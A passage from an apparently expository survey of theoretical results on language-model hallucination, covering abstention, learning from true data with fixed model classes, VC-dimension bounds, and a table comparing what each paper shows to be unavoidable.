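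Despite this result, a system that abstains can answer many questions. Suppose a program is asked whether a statement follows from the axioms and searches every proof of up to a million steps. It answers "yes" if it finds a proof, "no" if it finds a refutation, and "I don't know" otherwise. It is never wrong, and a higher limit lets it answer more questions. But whatever the limit, it will abstain on some statements that the axioms prove or refute. Without a limit, it would eventually settle all of those, but it would run forever on statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

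Some areas of mathematics avoid the problem completely, such as Presburger arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and addition but not multiplication. Imamura notes that a program can in principle settle every statement in it correctly. Xu and colleagues still list it among the problems prone to hallucination, because the time required grows so fast that no model with a realistic time limit could always finish. The two papers agree about the mathematics but differ on whether to limit the program's running time.

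A related theorem by Bastounis and colleagues (2024) also applies only to systems that never abstain. As *The Missing "I Don't Know"* summarises it, any such system that treats rewordings of a question consistently must hallucinate infinitely often on some class of problems, even within basic arithmetic. The summary cautions against applying this directly to language models, because nobody has shown that they are consistent in this way.

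None of these theorems measures how many correct answers a model would lose by abstaining in ordinary use. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates this loss with a simulated model that is well calibrated and wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its errors to 5% through abstention meant giving up 52% of its correct answers. The exact figure depends on the simulation, but it illustrates that calibration isn't enough to let a model avoid errors without losing many correct answers. The model also has to give clearly different levels of confidence to its right and wrong answers.

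### True examples and a choice between two models

The results about computation don't explain why a model might fail to learn simple facts from accurate data. Wu and colleagues address this in *No Free Lunch*. The training data are all true, and the learner has to choose a model from a fixed set, aiming to keep the hallucination rate below a chosen level. Developers impose a similar restriction when they fix a network's architecture, since training can then choose only among the models that architecture allows.

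Choosing between two models can go wrong even when one of them is right. Suppose the training data contain only true statements about chemistry. The first model always outputs 1901 as the year a certain bridge opened, and the second always outputs 1902.

| | Bridge opened in 1901 | Bridge opened in 1902 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | True statements about chemistry | True statements about chemistry |
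| Hallucination rate of model 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Hallucination rate of model 2 | 100% | 0% |

The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner can't use them to choose, and a million more statements about chemistry wouldn't change that. The learner will pick the wrong model at least half the time in one of the two cases, whatever method it uses.

In this example, the training data and the outputs of the two models share no statements. Wu and colleagues call this kind of example "fairly pathological" and prove a stronger theorem in which the training data overlap with both models' outputs.

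The strings are now numbers between 0 and 1. Model 1 picks a random number from the lower half and model 2 from the upper half. In one version of the world, every number in the lower half is true, along with a large but finite random selection from the upper half. In the other version, the halves swap roles. The training data come equally often from the true numbers in each half.

The wrong model has a hallucination rate of 100%, because a number picked at random from an interval has no chance of landing on one of finitely many points. The learner could recognise the half with finitely many truths if a number from it appeared twice. But with 1,000 training examples and a selection of many millions of numbers, a repeat is unlikely, and without one the data look the same in both versions of the world. For any number of examples, a large enough selection makes the learner pick the wrong model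 more than a third of the time in at least one version.

These results depend on forcing the learner to choose one of the two models. As Wu and colleagues point out, a learner that may produce any model can repeat its training data and never hallucinate. The theorem therefore shows that true data may not be enough to find the good model, even when a perfect one is available, but not that true data always lead to hallucination.

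### When the truth set has limited complexity

Since a model that only repeats its training data is of little use, Wu and colleagues also look for a learner that goes beyond the data safely. They assume that the truth set belongs to a known class of candidates with a finite *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension*, a measure of the class's complexity. The class *shatters* a group of strings if every way of marking each string true or false agrees with some candidate in the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the class shatters.

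The collection of integer languages used earlier, which contains ℤ and the sets Lₙ of all integers from −n upwards, has a VC dimension of 1. It shatters the single integer −3, which is true in L₅ and false in L₀. It can't shatter any pair, such as −3 and −1, because every candidate that contains the smaller integer also contains the larger. But if 1,000 unrelated statements can be true or false in every combination, the VC dimension is at least 1,000.

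Wu and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension d is finite, a learner that may produce any model can keep its hallucination rate below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The number of examples it needs is at most a constant times

(d × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

If ε and δ are both 1%, this expression is about 920 for d = 1 and about 461,000 for d = 1,000, using natural logarithms.

The learner first discards every candidate truth set that doesn't contain all the examples. It then considers only models whose hallucination rate would stay within the limit whichever remaining candidate was true, and picks the most informative of them. The real truth set is always among the remaining candidates, so the chosen model's hallucination rate stays within the limit. With enough examples, the source of the training data probably meets the same condition, in which case the chosen model is at least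 as informative as the source. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure isn't computationally efficient.

This positive result applies to the integer collection, even though no generator can always achieve both validity and exact breadth there. The generator that outputs only unseen integers above the smallest example lacks breadth if K is ℤ. But it gets a perfect score on one of Wu and colleagues' measures of information, the probability of producing something outside the training data.

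However, that measure is a weak substitute for breadth, because a model that produced the same new truth every time would also get a perfect score.

The result is least helpful for unrelated facts such as birthdays, which Kalai and colleagues treat as a case of high VC dimension. The number of examples needed can then grow with the number of facts. A finite VC dimension also doesn't help if the learner must choose from a fixed set of models. Suppose there are two candidate truth sets of 100 statements each, with one statement in common, and the learner must choose between two models that each draw evenly from a different set. If the training data contain only the shared statement, the learner can't tell which model is right, and the wrong one hallucinates 99% of the time. Wu and colleagues show that a learner can avoid this if the source of the training data is informative enough about which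 candidates are true.

### What each result makes unavoidable

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* groups the results of Xu, of Kalai and Vempala, and of Kalavasis and their colleagues together as a "theoretical ceiling". According to the paper, the trade-off theorem shows that a model's hallucination rate cannot be pushed below a critical threshold without causing mode collapse.

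The theorem contains no such threshold, because it concerns what a model can produce, not how often. A model that repeats training examples 99% of the time and otherwise draws from a distribution over all strings would hallucinate at most 1% of the time and could still produce every truth. It has full breadth as the theorem defines it, though few people would call its output varied.

The results therefore can't support a general claim that hallucination is inevitable. The table lists what each result shows to be unavoidable and the conditions under which the problem disappears or becomes small.

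| Source | What counts as a hallucination | What is unavoidable | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Any output except the single correct one | For every computable model, an error in some possible world | None under the formal definition; their discussion allows never answering and external knowledge |
| Suzuki and colleagues | An output outside the acceptable set | In some possible world, errors on infinitely many inputs | A low rate, given enough correct data |
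| Bowen Xu | False memorisation or false generalisation | The risk of error in new situations | Abstaining or repeating the training data, which gives up generalisation |
| Imamura | A wrong "yes" or "no" | In some domains, either a wrong answer or a gap in coverage | Abstaining |
| Wu and colleagues, *No Free Lunch* | Too high a rate of false statements | A high rate in the worst case, if the learner must choose from a fixed set of models | Repeating the training data; a truth set of finite VC dimension, if the learner may produce any model |
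| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any falsehood in the support | A falsehood or an omission, if the collection doesn't allow identification | Repeating the training data, which gives up breadth; negative examples, which preserve it |
| Kalai and Vempala | A statement that the source of the data can't produce | For calibrated models, a rate close to the share of facts seen only once | Repeating the training data, which gives up calibration |
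| Das and Srivastava | A statement that the source of the data can't produce | Some hallucination, with high probability, in any model that produces unseen statements | Only repeating the training data avoids it fully; a low rate is possible if unseen statements are rare |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | An output outside K | For some uncountable collections, errors that never stop | A low rate, which for some of these collections can fall to zero |
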